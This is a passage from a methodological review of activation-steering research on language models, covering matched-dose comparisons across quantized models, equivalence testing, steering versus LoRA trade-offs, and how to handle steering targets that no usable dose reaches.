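Here E₀ is the sentiment score without steering and E_max is the most extreme score on the curve. Bhandari and Wade started with f = 0.5. If the 16-bit model lost 10 points or more of accuracy at that level, they tried 0.4 and then 0.3. For most runs, f stayed at 0.5. They then read α* off each version's response curve and estimated the accuracy at α* by interpolating between the tested doses on either side.

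An invented example shows why each version needs its own dose. The target is 50 percent positive answers.

| Dose | Positive answers, 16-bit | Accuracy, 16-bit | Positive answers, 4-bit | Accuracy, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.90 | 20% | 0.87 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.86 | 42% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.85 | 50% | 0.83 |

Steering to the target level lowers capability by 4 points in both the 16-bit and the 4-bit model, but the 16-bit model reaches the target at a dose of 4 and the 4-bit model at a dose of 5. Comparing them both at a dose of 4 makes steering look less harmful to capability after compression, because the 4-bit model has lost only 2 points but has not yet reached the target.

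In the real experiment, the compressed versions needed coefficients between 0.74 and 1.12 times the 16-bit coefficient, and these were not consistently higher or lower than the 16-bit value. Their steering vectors pointed almost the same way as the 16-bit vectors. Across the whole study, the cosine similarity was at least 0.989 for 8-bit models and at least 0.945 for 4-bit models.

The rule matches the final level of sentiment, not the size of the change. If compression alone made a model's answers more positive, that model would need less steering to reach the target, and its capability loss would probably look smaller. This problem doesn't arise when researchers compare two methods on the same original model.

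### The equivalence margin

Bhandari and Wade subtracted the 16-bit model's capability loss from that of each compressed version. A positive difference means that steering reduces capability more after compression. The table gives the differences with 90 percent intervals.

| Model | 8-bit minus 16-bit | 4-bit minus 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.011 (−0.039 to 0.016) | 0.014 (−0.016 to 0.043) |
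| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.012 (−0.039 to 0.063) | 0.012 (−0.055 to 0.079) |
| Mistral-7B | −0.024 (−0.070 to 0.022) | −0.080 (−0.135 to −0.024) |
| Pooled | −0.010 (−0.026 to 0.007) | −0.017 (−0.067 to 0.033) |

Llama's 4-bit interval includes zero, but it also includes an extra loss of nearly 8 points, so it does not show that the two losses are equal. To claim equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter. Bhandari and Wade chose a margin of 0.03, or three percentage points of accuracy. They call a result equivalent if the whole 90 percent interval lies between −0.03 and 0.03, meaningfully worse if the whole interval lies above 0.03, and inconclusive otherwise.

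The pooled 8-bit result counts as equivalent. The pooled 4-bit result counts as inconclusive because the data are compatible with both a negligible difference and one larger than the margin. The data therefore don't show that 4-bit steering causes more capability loss, and they come close to ruling out a meaningful extra loss, since the upper end of the 4-bit interval is only 0.003 above the margin.

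All six single-model results are inconclusive too, mainly because the samples are small. Each difference depends on four accuracies. If these were independent and close to 0.88, five runs of 200 questions would give an interval of about ±0.04, which is too wide for the margin of 0.03. Using the same questions for several conditions narrows the interval, but not always enough.

The margin is also wide compared with the losses. The 16-bit models lost 2 to 5 points on average when steered, so a loss could double from 3 points to 6 and the increase would only just reach the margin. The pooled 8-bit interval is more informative than its label, since it ends at an extra loss of 0.7 points.

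However, that interval uses a normal approximation, which takes little account of how hard it is to estimate the variation between models from only three. Bhandari and Wade used the more cautious t distribution for the five runs within each model. Using it for the pooled 8-bit result would give an interval from about −0.039 to 0.020. The label would change to inconclusive, although the interval would still exclude an extra loss of 3 points. They present the pooled results as descriptive because their revised plan calls for twelve combinations of model and behaviour, and this analysis has three.

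### Mistral's lower starting accuracy

Before any steering, compressing Mistral from 16 bits to 4 bits lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 0.544 to 0.351 in the sentiment runs, and from 0.545 to 0.365 in the runs for a second experiment, on answer length. Accuracy for Qwen and Llama stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 at every precision.

Loss is measured from each version's own unsteered accuracy, so the comparison leaves out this fall. That is correct for measuring the loss caused by steering, but it can mislead someone choosing a model. If steering lowered the accuracy of both versions of Mistral by 3 points, their losses would match, yet the 16-bit version would still solve about 51 percent of the problems and the 4-bit version 32 percent. The same 3 points would also be a larger share of the 4-bit version's starting accuracy. A matched comparison therefore needs the starting accuracies beside the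 losses.

The low starting point may also distort the measured loss. The 4-bit Mistral appeared to lose 8 points less from steering than the 16-bit version, and Bhandari and Wade suggest that a model which has already lost 18 points has less left to lose. But the 16-bit models lost 2 to 5 points, so a difference of −8 implies that the 4-bit Mistral became about 3 to 6 points more accurate when steered. A low starting point can't produce a gain, so it can only be part of the explanation. The gain may be noise, or steering may have changed how the model wrote out its answers.

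Mistral is also the reason the pooled 4-bit estimate is negative (−0.017), since the estimates for Qwen and Llama are both slightly positive. Bhandari and Wade had planned to treat a pooled estimate as merely descriptive if real differences between models accounted for more than half of the variation in the estimates. That share was 81 percent for the 4-bit results, so the average doesn't describe any of the three models well.

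### A capability test that hardly registered steering

Bhandari and Wade originally planned to measure capability with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The model reads each question once, and the software compares the probabilities of the answer letters. The MMLU score stayed flat across the whole range of steering coefficients they tested, which could have suggested that steering does no harm at any strength.

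The cause was that they added the vector only at the last token position. When a model writes a long answer, each new token is the last one in its turn, so the vector is added at every step, and later tokens also draw on the steered activations of earlier ones. A 200-token solution to an arithmetic problem receives about 200 additions, while an MMLU question receives only one, after the model has processed the rest of the question without steering.

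To check that MMLU could detect damage, Bhandari and Wade added the vector at every token position, and the score fell from 0.80 to 0.36. They replaced MMLU with GSM8K as the main test and recorded the change to their plan. Other researchers can run a similar check by including a dose that clearly ruins the model's written answers. If the capability score doesn't move at that dose, a stable score at lower doses isn't evidence that the model kept its capabilities.

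The GSM8K scores needed a separate correction because the software that extracted the final number had missed some correct answers. Rescoring the stored answers changed the result for 1,644 items. One Llama run had appeared to lose too much accuracy at every level of sentiment, but it passed after the correction.

Raj's results also show how little multiple-choice tests can reveal about other abilities. Raj reversed the comparison by fixing the permitted loss at 1, 3 or 5 points on three multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, and looking for the largest change in behaviour within that limit. A coefficient qualified only if the lower end of the confidence interval for every test stayed within the limit.

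Raj then retested the chosen coefficients on new questions, for 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction. With a limit of 1 point, 32 combinations allowed no steering, and only 9 of the other 24 coefficients still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. This rose to 40 of 55 with a limit of 3 points and 43 of 56 with a limit of 5 points.

The coefficients chosen under the 3-point limit still lowered GSM8K accuracy by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the limit. Raj used only 64 arithmetic questions, so the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. The gap may come partly from the number of steered tokens and partly from arithmetic being more fragile than the abilities behind the other tests. Either way, limiting the loss on one test does not guarantee the same limit on another.

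### Comparing methods at their best settings

Many benchmarks look for the best setting of each method and compare the results. Most comparisons of steering with fine-tuning do not match the size of the two methods' effects. The next table gives invented capability losses for a steering vector and a LoRA adapter at four trait scores.

| Trait score | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with steering | 1 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
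| Loss with the adapter | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose a benchmark rates each setting by subtracting twice the capability loss from the trait score. The adapter's best rating is 68, at a trait score of 80, and the steering vector's best is 50, so the adapter wins. But someone who wanted a trait score of 40 would lose half as much capability with steering. If the benchmark subtracted twelve times the loss instead, steering would win 16 to 8, even though the losses at each setting are the same.

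Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used this kind of design for 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma-2 models. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept (C), how well it related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The combined score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. For each concept and method, the researchers chose the strength that scored best on five of ten instructions and tested it on the other five. LoRA scored 0.615 on average, and the averaged-difference vector scored 0.239.

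This is good evidence that LoRA offered a better compromise, but it does not show how much capability each method loses at the same concept rating. An answer that fully expresses the concept but only partly addresses the instruction (ratings of 2, 1 and 2) scores 1.5, the same as one that partly expresses the concept and fully addresses the instruction (1, 2 and 2). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that the chosen strength depends on how the benchmark weighs capability against the presence of the concept.

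The ranking also depends on how researchers select the features they steer with. In *AxBench*, features from sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into separate patterns) did poorly. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select the features, which brought the score close to LoRA's.

How researchers obtain the vector also matters. Xu and colleagues used the harmonic-mean score to compare interventions at tuned settings. They trained a steering vector and a LoRA adapter with the same ordinary fine-tuning objective, and also tested an averaged-difference vector, which needs no training.

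| Intervention | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged-difference vector | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Trained vector | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| Trained LoRA adapter | 1.52 | 1.32 |

The trained vector scored close to the adapter in Gemma and above it in Qwen. The averaged-difference vector scored well below both. A study that compares only an averaged-difference vector with LoRA may therefore measure the benefit of training more than the difference between changing activations and changing weights. Each score covers ten concepts with eight test items per concept, so the small gap between the two trained interventions in Gemma means little.

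Xu and colleagues measured response curves for steering vectors, adapters and direct weight changes, and found that the curves had similar shapes. To compare the interventions at a matched effect, a researcher would choose one level of preference for the trait, find the multiplier at which each intervention produces it, and compare the model's ability to give valid answers at those multipliers.

### Trade-off curves for steering and fine-tuning

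Plotting side effects against the effect avoids having to choose a single best setting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) plots them this way for 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. One axis shows the concept rating, from 0 to 2. The other shows the average deterioration on eleven measures, including fluency, mathematics, social bias and refusals, each as a share of its full range. Wherever two curves reach the same concept rating, a reader can compare their side effects.

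Any steering method in the plot that expressed concepts more strongly than a written instruction also caused more side effects on average. The researchers repeated the analysis with a million random weightings of the eleven measures. When all weightings were equally likely, this result held in at least 99.8 percent of cases on both models. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, it held in 89 percent of cases on the smaller model and 92 percent on the larger.

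The ranking was different when each method was used at its best settings. The strongest steering method was a version of the token-by-token approach from *Steer Like the LLM*, applied at every layer. On English prompts, it improved the *AxBench* score by 1.18 in the larger model, compared with 1.03 for the written instruction. The two results are compatible because the *AxBench* score counts only the concept, relevance and fluency, and because stronger expression of the concept can offset side effects that a matched comparison would reveal.

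The comparison with fine-tuning is less complete, because Yang and colleagues tested LoRA and full fine-tuning at only one strength each, but many steering methods at up to 14. Ranking methods by their best setting favours those tested at more settings. Full fine-tuning was also tested on only 20 concepts, compared with up to 500 for the other methods.

Even so, some results happen to be nearly matched. The table shows changes from the unsteered model on English prompts, averaged over 50 concepts. All three ratings run from 0 to 2. Jin and colleagues designed the flow-time controller.

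| Model | Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Flow-time controller | 1.061 | 0.671 | 0.146 |
| Gemma-2-9B | LoRA | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.105 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Token-by-token steering | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Averaged-difference vector | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 |

In the smaller model, LoRA and the flow-time controller produced almost the same gain, but the controller reduced relevance more than twice as much and fluency five times as much. In the larger model, LoRA and token-by-token steering had almost the same losses, but steering produced a much larger gain. The averaged-difference vector did worse than LoRA on all three measures, so the two can be compared without matching their effects.

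These pairs suggest that neither steering nor fine-tuning is always better, but they are weak evidence for any particular ranking because the matches are accidental and hold only for averages over concepts. The pairs also cover only two kinds of side effect. Five of the eleven measures in the full plot come from answer probabilities read in a single pass, so those five could miss damage from methods that steer only a few token positions, as MMLU did for Bhandari and Wade.

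The amount of training data can also change which method ranks higher. With 144 examples per concept, LoRA raised the larger model's *AxBench* score by 0.69, while the averaged-difference vector raised it by 0.35. In a separate test with 24 examples, the gains were 0.09 for LoRA and 0.21 for the vector. In the smaller model, LoRA still outperformed the vector with 24 examples.

*Steer2Edit* (2026) reports another direct comparison with little training data. One of its three tests plots accuracy against the length of the model's reasoning. Full fine-tuning shortened the reasoning, but mostly with the same trade-off between length and accuracy as activation steering. A rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, had too little effect to be matched with steering at a useful level, so the test does not show whether LoRA preserves capability better or worse.

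### What a matched comparison would require

Few studies make this comparison directly. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weights to Activations* that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompting. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) lists as a limitation that it did not compare steered models with models trained to show the same behaviour. Sprejer and colleagues, who tested one steering strength, recommend measuring the whole trade-off curve in future work.

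A matched experiment would need a response curve for the fine-tuned model as well as for the steering vector. Researchers could get the fine-tuned model's curve by scaling an adapter or testing a series of saved checkpoints. They could then choose several trait scores that both methods reach, adjust each method to produce those scores on calibration prompts, and confirm the match on held-out prompts. Testing several levels matters because the curves may cross, as they do in the invented example above.

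Both methods start from the same model, so the original accuracy cancels out when researchers subtract one loss from the other. The difference depends only on the two accuracies at the matched doses, which makes the comparison more precise than one between compressed models. Even so, with accuracies near 0.88 and an equivalence margin of 0.03, researchers would need about 2,000 independent questions per method for an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence when the true losses are the same. Giving both methods the same questions would reduce that number, but uncertainty in the matched doses would increase it.

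## Targets that no usable dose reaches

A comparison at matched effect needs a dose that produces the target level in every model, and sometimes no such dose exists. Bhandari and Wade ran into this problem when they steered the length of a model's reasoning instead of its sentiment. They could lengthen the reasoning gradually until the text ran on without end, but they could shorten it by only 12 to 30 percent before the models returned empty answers.

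### Longer and shorter reasoning

Bhandari and Wade built the vector from pairs of wordy and terse answers to the same prompts. They added Gemma-2-9B to the three models from the sentiment runs and again tested each model at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Length can be measured without a judge, so they used the median token count of the answers that ended properly. An answer failed if it had not ended after 2,048 tokens or got stuck repeating itself.

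Lengthening worked smoothly at first. In Qwen, the median answer length rose from 203 tokens without steering to 258 at a coefficient of 40. At higher doses the answers grew towards the 2,048-token limit, and eventually none ended before reaching it. In one run of the 4-bit Qwen at a coefficient of 60, the median length of the answers that did end was 725 tokens.

Shortening had no comparable range. The models gave slightly shorter answers over a few doses, then empty answers at higher doses. Compression hardly changed this, and the empty answers began at about the same doses at all three precisions.

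Suppose a researcher wants to halve the length of the reasoning and extends a straight line from each model's best result. The last column gives the strongest negative dose at which failures were still rare.

| Model | Largest shortening | Dose | Extrapolated dose for 50% | Last usable dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 30% | −6 | −10 | −6 |
| Mistral-7B | about 27% | −4 | −7.4 | −4 |
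| Qwen2.5-7B | about 15% | −25 | −83 | −40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | about 12% | −160 | −667 | −200 |

All four extrapolated doses lie beyond the usable range. In Qwen and Gemma, the best result came before the last usable dose, so the curve had already levelled off and higher doses gained nothing. Researchers should therefore not extrapolate beyond the sweep, since the measurements inside it do not show where the output will collapse.

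### Matched doses that landed on the collapse

The rule for choosing the target level also went wrong. As in the sentiment runs, it set the target a fraction f (0.5, 0.4 or 0.3) of the way from the unsteered score to E_max, the most extreme score on the curve. When every answer at a dose failed, the software recorded a median length of zero, which the rule treated as an effect of steering.

An invented example shows the consequence for a vector that lengthens answers:

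| Dose | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of completed answers | 200 | 230 | 260 | 300 | none |
| Failed answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% |

The software records 0 at a dose of 80. The rule takes this 0 as the extreme because it is 200 tokens from the baseline, while the longest median, 300, is only 100 tokens away. With f = 0.5, the target becomes 100 tokens, half the normal length. The curve passes through 100 only as it drops between doses 60 and 80, where interpolation gives a dose of about 73. Nobody has tested that dose, and a large share of the answers there would probably fail.

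In the real data, the extreme was the collapse for Qwen, Llama and Gemma. For Mistral, it was the peak in length, inflated by runaway answers, just before the collapse. The study's one safeguard was to reject a run if the 16-bit model lost 10 or more points of accuracy at all three levels. Only 3 of the 20 runs with the 16-bit model passed.

Bhandari and Wade then compared capability losses by the share of answers that failed at the tested doses on either side of the chosen one. When fewer than 5 percent failed on both sides, accuracy on arithmetic problems fell by 0.08 on average. When at least 30 percent failed on one side, it fell by 0.53. Some of this difference is automatic because an unfinished solution counts as wrong. If 60 percent of the solutions fail, accuracy cannot exceed 40 percent. The larger drop therefore mostly measures the collapse and is little evidence of how longer reasoning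 affects accuracy.

### Setting the level from the surviving doses

To fix this, Bhandari and Wade drop every dose at which more than 10 percent of the answers fail, then set E_max to the largest effect among the remaining doses. In the example, doses 0, 20 and 40 remain, and E_max is 260 tokens. The target becomes 230 tokens, which the model produces at a dose of 20 with no failures.

The repair allowed many more runs to pass the safeguard. Without it, between zero and two of each model's five 16-bit runs passed. Dropping only the doses at which every answer failed raised this to between two and four, and the 10 percent limit raised it to between three and five. The chosen doses also became more consistent, with the standard deviation across Qwen's runs falling from 18 to 8.

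At the repaired doses, lengthening reduced the 16-bit models' accuracy only slightly, by between 0.006 for Qwen and 0.023 for Mistral. Llama's loss varied more, averaging 0.021 at 16 bits but 0.231 at 8 bits. The 8-bit loss had a standard deviation of 0.327, so a few runs probably account for most of it.

These losses are provisional. Bhandari and Wade measured accuracy only near the doses that the original rule chose. For Qwen and Gemma, the repaired doses are two to four grid steps from the nearest measurement, so their losses are interpolated. The safeguard also rejects runs that lose too much accuracy, so an average over the accepted runs understates the loss. Bhandari and Wade disclose that they adopted the repair after seeing the rule fail, and they also report results for limits of 5 and 25 percent. With about ten prompts per dose, the 10 percent limit allows one failed answer but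 not two, so a single answer can decide whether a dose is kept.

The repair did not produce a comparison for shortening. Levels were measured against an empty answer, so the lowest (f = 0.3) required a 30 percent cut in length. Bhandari and Wade report that no model reached this before collapsing, though Llama came close. Measuring against each model's largest usable cut would have made some level reachable by definition. But Gemma's largest usable cut was 12 percent, and 30 percent of that is less than 4 percent, which is too small to detect reliably with ten prompts. They did not measure accuracy for shortened answers, so the effect of even a 12 percent cut on accuracy is unknown.

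### Whether to count failed answers

Leaving failed answers out of the median introduces its own bias, because they are not a random sample. Suppose seven of ten steered answers have lengths of 150, 200, 250, 300, 350, 400 and 450 tokens, and the other three never end. The median of the seven is 300. If the three endless answers count as longer than the rest, the median of the ten is 375, so dropping the failures understates the lengthening. Bhandari and Wade report the failure rate as a main result alongside the length, so readers can see where this bias is likely to be large.

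Counting unreadable answers in the total can also mislead. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, models choose between two ways of handling a situation, such as tidying up or leaving things as they are. The score is the share of all answers, readable or not, that choose option A. Suppose a model chooses A in 40 of 100 answers without steering. With strong steering towards B, it chooses A in 5 answers and B in 5, and the other 90 are unreadable. The score falls from 40 to 5 percent, which looks like successful steering towards B, even though only 5 percent of the answers choose B.

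The paper reports false effects of this kind at some early layers, where steering in one direction made the answers unreadable. Its rule therefore accepts a range of doses only if fewer than 1 percent of answers are unreadable, both on average and at the worst dose. The layer sweeps used 20 test scenarios per behaviour. If each scenario had one answer, a single unreadable answer would be 5 percent, so the rule would allow none.

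Setting a limit on failures works better than either way of counting them. Researchers can calculate the trait score only at doses within the limit and report the failure rate beside each score.

### Reporting a bound or lowering the target

Researchers should steer in both directions before calling a target unreachable. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin and colleagues could reach only one of the four optimism targets in each model, and none of the hallucination targets in Gemma. But they tested only doses of zero and above, and some of the targets they missed lie below the level that the model shows without steering. A negative dose might have reached those targets.

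If the target is still out of reach, the most direct choice is to say so and report the best usable result as a bound. For Qwen, the report could state that no usable dose down to −40 shortened the reasoning by more than about 15 percent. This bound applies only to that vector, layer and prompt, and a dose between two tested ones might shorten the reasoning slightly more. For traits that steering only suppresses, such as persistence in Yap's agent, the upper bound is the unsteered level.

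When one method reaches the target and another yields only a bound, the first is clearly better at reaching it, but we can't calculate the difference in capability loss at the target. The second method's loss at its highest usable dose shouldn't be used instead, because it corresponds to a weaker effect.

Lowering the target for every method makes the comparison possible again. For example, all four of Bhandari and Wade's models could be compared at a 10 percent cut. But side effects, and the differences between them, are smaller at low doses, which makes the methods harder to tell apart. In the simplified theory of steering, the extra prediction loss grows with the square of a small dose. If roughly the same holds for accuracy, halving the effect leaves a quarter of the accuracy difference between two methods, and detecting it with the same confidence takes about 16 times as many test questions.

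Researchers should choose the new target from the response curves alone, before anyone looks at the capability losses. Otherwise they could, even unintentionally, pick the level at which a favoured method does best.

### Changing the layer, vector or controller

A target that is out of reach with one vector at one layer may be easy to reach by steering at another layer. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, the range of behaviour that Llama-3.1-8B could cover with readable answers, averaged over five behaviours, was 0.82 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1 around layers 8 to 12, but below 0.30 after layer 14.

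Where the vector is added within a layer matters too. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered only three attention heads (units that pass information between tokens) instead of the whole residual stream. They took the highest trait score available at each coherence level from 80 upwards and averaged these scores. For humour in Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 17.8 with the vector in the residual stream at the end of the layer and 60.7 with it in the three heads.

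The heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama-3.1-8B. In the other three Llama tests, which tried to increase evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the residual stream just after attention worked better. In the two larger models that Izawa and colleagues examined, such heads were spread over several layers, so finding them may take more work.

Retraining a learned controller can also extend its range. Jin and colleagues' first Qwen controller for evil could reach targets of 20, 40 and 60 but not 80. After further training, a target of 80 produced a score of 90.6 with a coherence of 80. In Llama, further training brought an evil target of 60 within range of the fitted curve, and the answers scored 56.0, but their coherence was only 65.2, too low for the dose to be usable.

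Other researchers have cut reasoning length by much more. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) shortened it by 34 to 67 percent with no loss of accuracy. They built the vector from 50 pairs, each containing a model's own long solution and a concise, mostly mathematical one from GPT-4o. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) replaces the fixed vector with a nonlinear controller and also reports shorter reasoning with better accuracy.

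These results show that 12 to 30 percent is not a general limit, but they don't show that a better vector would have solved Bhandari and Wade's problem. Azizi and colleagues steered models trained to reason at length, which repeat and double-check their steps. In their example, such a model used 603 tokens to add three polynomials. Bhandari and Wade's Qwen averaged about 200 tokens before steering, so it had much less to cut. Running both vectors on the same models would settle the question.

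Any such change creates a new intervention, which needs its own response curve. If researchers try ten layers for the method that missed the target and only one for the other, the first method's advantage, if any, may come from the extra search. To keep the comparison fair, researchers should make a similar number of attempts with each method and test the final settings on new prompts.

### Adding a prompt

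A written instruction can move the starting point closer to the target, so the vector needs to produce a smaller change. In Gemma-2-2B, Yang and colleagues found that a written instruction alone raised the concept rating by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered relevance by 0.11. The averaged-difference vector, at its best setting, raised the concept rating by 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27.

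Researchers can combine an instruction, which has no continuous strength setting, with a vector, which has one. Izawa and colleagues did this in half of their tests, using the system prompt to bring out a trait and the vector to reduce it. Someone who wants a moderate level of humour could similarly prompt for more than that and use a vector to reduce it to the target.

The maximum level of behaviour that steering can produce can also depend on the model's persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured how often a model chose the task that steering promoted over another harmless task. The probability levelled off at about 0.5 with the default assistant but rose above 0.7 with an evil persona. Steering the two tasks against each other brought it close to 1 with every persona, so in this case changing how the vector was applied helped more than changing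 the persona.

If only the steering vector is tested with an added prompt, the experiment compares a vector plus a prompt with the other method alone. Researchers should either give the prompt to every method or present the combination as a separate method. They should also measure capability loss relative to the original model without the prompt, because a prompted baseline would hide any damage the prompt itself causes.

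### Fixing the cost instead of the effect

Some targets can be reached only with too much loss of capability. Researchers can then set a limit on that loss and report the largest effect within it, as Raj did for 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction. The table shows how many of the chosen coefficients still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions.

| Permitted loss | Combinations steered | Held up | Share of those steered | Share of all 56 |
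|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Most failures at the 1-point limit were failures of capability, since 23 of the 24 coefficients still changed the behaviour in the intended direction. Across all the limits, the probability of the target answer changed by an average of 0.124 on the new questions and 0.125 on the old ones.

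Some of the failures may occur because Raj's rule is strict. It applies the limit to the lower end of the 95 percent interval for the change in accuracy. Suppose steering changes 5 percent of the results on a test of 1,500 questions, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The true loss is zero, but the lower end of the interval is about −1.1 points, so this harmless dose would fail the 1-point limit. Raj acknowledges that the low figure may partly reflect this kind of uncertainty. More questions would narrow the intervals and give a fairer test of a strict limit.

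Raising the limit from 3 to 5 points added only three successes, so 3 points looks like a reasonable compromise for these models and behaviours. The success rate at that limit still varied from 8 of 14 in Mistral to 12 of 14 in Qwen.

Azizi and colleagues limit a different cost, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far steering moves the next-token probabilities from their original values. They derive a formula for the largest dose that keeps the divergence below a budget ε, which they set to 0.001. When the logits change almost in proportion to the dose, their formula simplifies to

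largest dose ≈ 2√ε / a

where a is the length of the change in the logits per unit of dose. A budget four times as large therefore only doubles the permitted dose. Estimating a requires no full sweep of generated answers, but a small shift in next-token probabilities does not guarantee that accuracy stays the same over a long answer.

Two methods with the same permitted loss will usually reach different trait scores, so comparing them this way shows which one achieves more within the limit. It does not show which one would do less damage if both reached a trait score of 40. The result also depends on which tests measure the loss, as Raj's arithmetic results showed.

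### Averages that leave out the failures

The last two columns of Raj's table differ because the published percentages leave out combinations in which no steering was allowed. At the 1-point limit, this more than doubles the apparent success rate, from 16 to 37.5 percent. The same kind of omission can reverse a ranking, as it did for Llama and Qwen in *Persona Dosing*. Suppose two methods receive the same ten targets and miss them by these amounts:

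| Method | Five easy targets | Three harder targets | Two hardest targets | Average over targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 points each | not reached | not reached | 3.0 |
| B | 2 points each | 10 points each | not reached | 5.0 |

Method A has the smaller average error, but B is more accurate on all five targets that both can reach, and it reaches three more. Comparing the methods on only the shared targets ranks them correctly, with errors of 2 points for B and 3 for A. The report should also give the coverage, 8 of 10 targets for B and 5 of 10 for A, because a comparison on shared targets doesn't show B's wider range.

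With more than two methods, comparing them in pairs is better. If a third method reached only two of the ten targets, comparing all three on their shared targets would leave only those two targets and discard most of the evidence about the other two methods.

Another option is to count the distance from an unreached target to the nearest usable score as the error. Suppose the ten targets are 10, 20, ..., 100, and the highest usable scores are 50 for A and 80 for B. A misses the target of 60 by 10 points, the target of 70 by 20, and so on. The average errors over all ten targets are 16.5 for A and 7.0 for B. This method uses every target, but the gap between A and B depends on how many high targets the researcher included. Jin and colleagues do something similar when they compare the highest coherent trait scores. If no tested dose keeps coherence at 75 or above, they count the trait as zero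 instead of leaving it out of the average.

When a method hits a target with unusable text, counting that as a success makes the method's average error misleadingly low. In *Persona Dosing*, excluding the three targets that Llama hit with coherence below 75 raises its average error from 6.1 to 6.6.

Graphs can also leave out failures. In their plots of side effects against concept ratings, Yang and colleagues omit the weakest methods, those whose concept rating never reaches 0.2, to keep the plots readable. They say so in the caption, but a reader who judged steering by the curves alone would still overestimate how well it works.
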